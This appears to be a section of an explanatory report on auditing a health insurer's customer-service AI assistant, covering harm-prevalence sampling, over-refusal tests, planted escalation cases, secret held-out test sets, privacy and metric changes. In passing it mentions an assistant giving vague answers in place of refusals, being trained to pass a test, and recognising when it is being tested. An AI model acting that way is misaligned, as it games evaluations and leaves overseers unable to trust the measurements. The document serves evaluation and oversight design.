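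Inspecting an assistant means having experienced people read its conversations, try the product and talk privately to the staff who take over its cases. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o before any metric showed it. The insurer should have inspectors read some randomly chosen conversations as well as those its software flags, because the software may miss the same problems as the metrics. Inspectors can become too friendly with the team or disagree with each other, so two of them should sometimes judge the same conversations separately.

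### Five metrics for the insurer

The table combines these designs into a set of metrics for the imaginary insurer's assistant.

| Metric | Likeliest way to game it | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful answers in a random sample of real conversations | Narrow the definition of harm, or leave awkward conversations out of the sample | Outside reviewers re-label 20% of the sample and check its source list against the server logs |
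| Over-refusal on harmless requests matched to harmful ones | Train the assistant on the wording of the test, or have it give vague answers instead of refusing | Reviewers look for needless refusals and useless answers in real conversations |
| Confirmed resolution, from asking customers a week later | Ask mainly customers who are likely to be satisfied | The response rate, and repeat contacts by phone, email and chat |
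| Missed escalations, found by reviewing conversations the assistant kept | Decide that borderline cases did not need a human | Planted test cases in which the right decision is clear |
| A held-out test that no training team sees | Learn the questions from logs or from repeated attempts | Freshly written questions on the same subjects |

AI and software companies already use versions of several of these designs. OpenAI and Meta estimate prevalence, AI developers test for over-refusal, Zendesk uses a second model to check resolutions, and Gray Swan keeps its test items secret. OpenAI's replay of real conversations is the best test of such a method on an AI product. The evidence that random assignment of auditors, repeat checks and unpredictable timing reduce gaming comes from factories and roads, so applying it to the insurer is an analogy.

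### How many conversations are enough?

If reviewers find 150 harmful answers in a random sample of 100,000 conversations, the estimated prevalence is 0.15%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 100,000) = 0.00024, or 0.024 percentage points

The true figure is probably between 0.126% and 0.174%. If next month's sample contains 120 cases, the apparent 20% improvement could be chance, because the drop is only 30 cases and the margin of error on the difference is about 32. Halving that margin would require four times as many conversations.

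Finding no cases doesn't mean there are none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3 ÷ n. A reviewer who reads 300 conversations and finds nothing harmful can rule out rates above about 1%. If the insurer has a million conversations a month, up to about 10,000 of them could still be harmful.

Reading 100,000 conversations at two minutes each would take over 3,300 hours. The insurer could instead have software scan the sample and reviewers read what it flags, but the reviewers would also have to check what it didn't flag. Suppose the software flags 1,000 conversations and reviewers confirm that 120 are harmful. They then read 3,000 of the other 99,000 and find no harmful ones. The upper bound for the unflagged conversations is 0.1%, or 99 more harmful ones, so the sample could contain from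 120 to about 219. That uncertainty is much larger than the 0.024-point margin, which assumes that someone labelled every conversation correctly.

These formulas also assume that conversations are independent, but one distressed customer may start twenty chats in a week. The insurer should therefore sample customers first and then pick one conversation from each. That gives the share of customers affected, which the insurer should report separately from the share of conversations.

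### Checking the other four metrics

Customer surveys have a different weakness, which is that many customers do not reply. Suppose the insurer contacts 1,000 customers, 300 reply, and 240 of those say their problem was solved. The team could report a rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 700 had their problem solved, to 94%, if all of them did. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. The insurer would do better to telephone a random sample of the customers who did not reply and to check its payment records.

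Missed escalations are so rare that a random search finds few of them. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) describe a useful alternative from medicine, in which trained people visit clinics posing as ordinary patients, then assess the doctor, the medical assistants and how easy the clinic was to navigate. The insurer could likewise have trained testers contact the assistant posing as customers in distress. If the assistant correctly escalates 180 of 200 planted cases, it catches 90% of them, give or take about four percentage points.

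Planted cases measure only the kinds of distress that testers thought to imitate, so they cannot replace the review of real conversations. Testers should reveal themselves before a crisis worker spends long on the call. The insurer should also publish the number of false alarms, because an assistant that escalated everyone would catch every planted case.

For the held-out test, an outside organisation could write 1,000 harmful requests and split them at random into two halves. The training team gets one half to practise on, and the organisation keeps the other secret. If the attack success rate is 2% on the practice half and 9% on the secret half, the difference is too large to be chance, and the team has probably trained the assistant to pass the test. Without a random split, the rates might differ because the secret requests were harder.

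The test requests are hard to keep secret because they have to pass through the assistant's own servers. Someone outside the training team should control the server logs and keep them out of the training data. The organisation should also limit how often it reports scores, so that a team can't submit many versions and keep the one that scored best by chance. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, which is one reason to keep sampling real conversations.

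### Privacy limits on sampling

Customers tell a health insurer about illnesses, debts and sometimes thoughts of suicide, and most won't expect a stranger to read what they wrote. The insurer should tell them about the reviews and check which laws apply. European data protection law, for example, gives health information special protection. The insurer can also remove names, let reviewers read only on a secure system, and delete the copies after a fixed time. But a conversation that mentions a rare disease in a small town can still identify the customer after names are removed.

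Complete anonymity would prevent anyone from contacting a customer whom a reviewer finds to be in danger. The insurer could give a small crisis team the key that links conversations to names, and let reviewers ask that team to act.

Some customers will refuse to let anyone review their conversations, and they may differ from the rest. Suppose 10% opt out and the prevalence among the others is 0.15%. If it is three times as high among those who opted out, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 0.45%, or 0.18%. The insurer cannot learn the prevalence among those who opted out from the sample, but it can publish the share who opted out and a range of plausible results. It should not publish a table so detailed that it shows one suicidal customer in a named town.

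### Running old and new metrics side by side

Changing a metric can make earlier and later figures impossible to compare, as happened with England's ambulance categories. The insurer can avoid this by calculating both the old and new metrics on the same conversations for several months.

Suppose a broader definition of a harmful answer replaces the old one. In the same 100,000 conversations, reviewers find 150 harmful answers under the old definition and 210 under the new one. Next quarter they find 190 under the new definition. That is a fall of 20, which is small enough to be chance, but someone who saw only the published figures of 150 and 190 would think the number had risen.

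Reviewers should apply both definitions without knowing which one the health insurer prefers. This roughly doubles the labelling work during the trial. The trial should include busy and quiet months, because customers ask different questions when they renew their policies. The insurer should also announce at the start which metric will count and from what date. Otherwise its managers could wait and choose the one that makes them look better.

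A trial in which the new metric has no consequences cannot show how people will behave once it does. The insurer could first introduce the consequences in a few randomly chosen teams and keep auditing every team's records. If the metric improves only in those teams, but their customers contact the insurer again as often as before, the teams have probably learned to game it.
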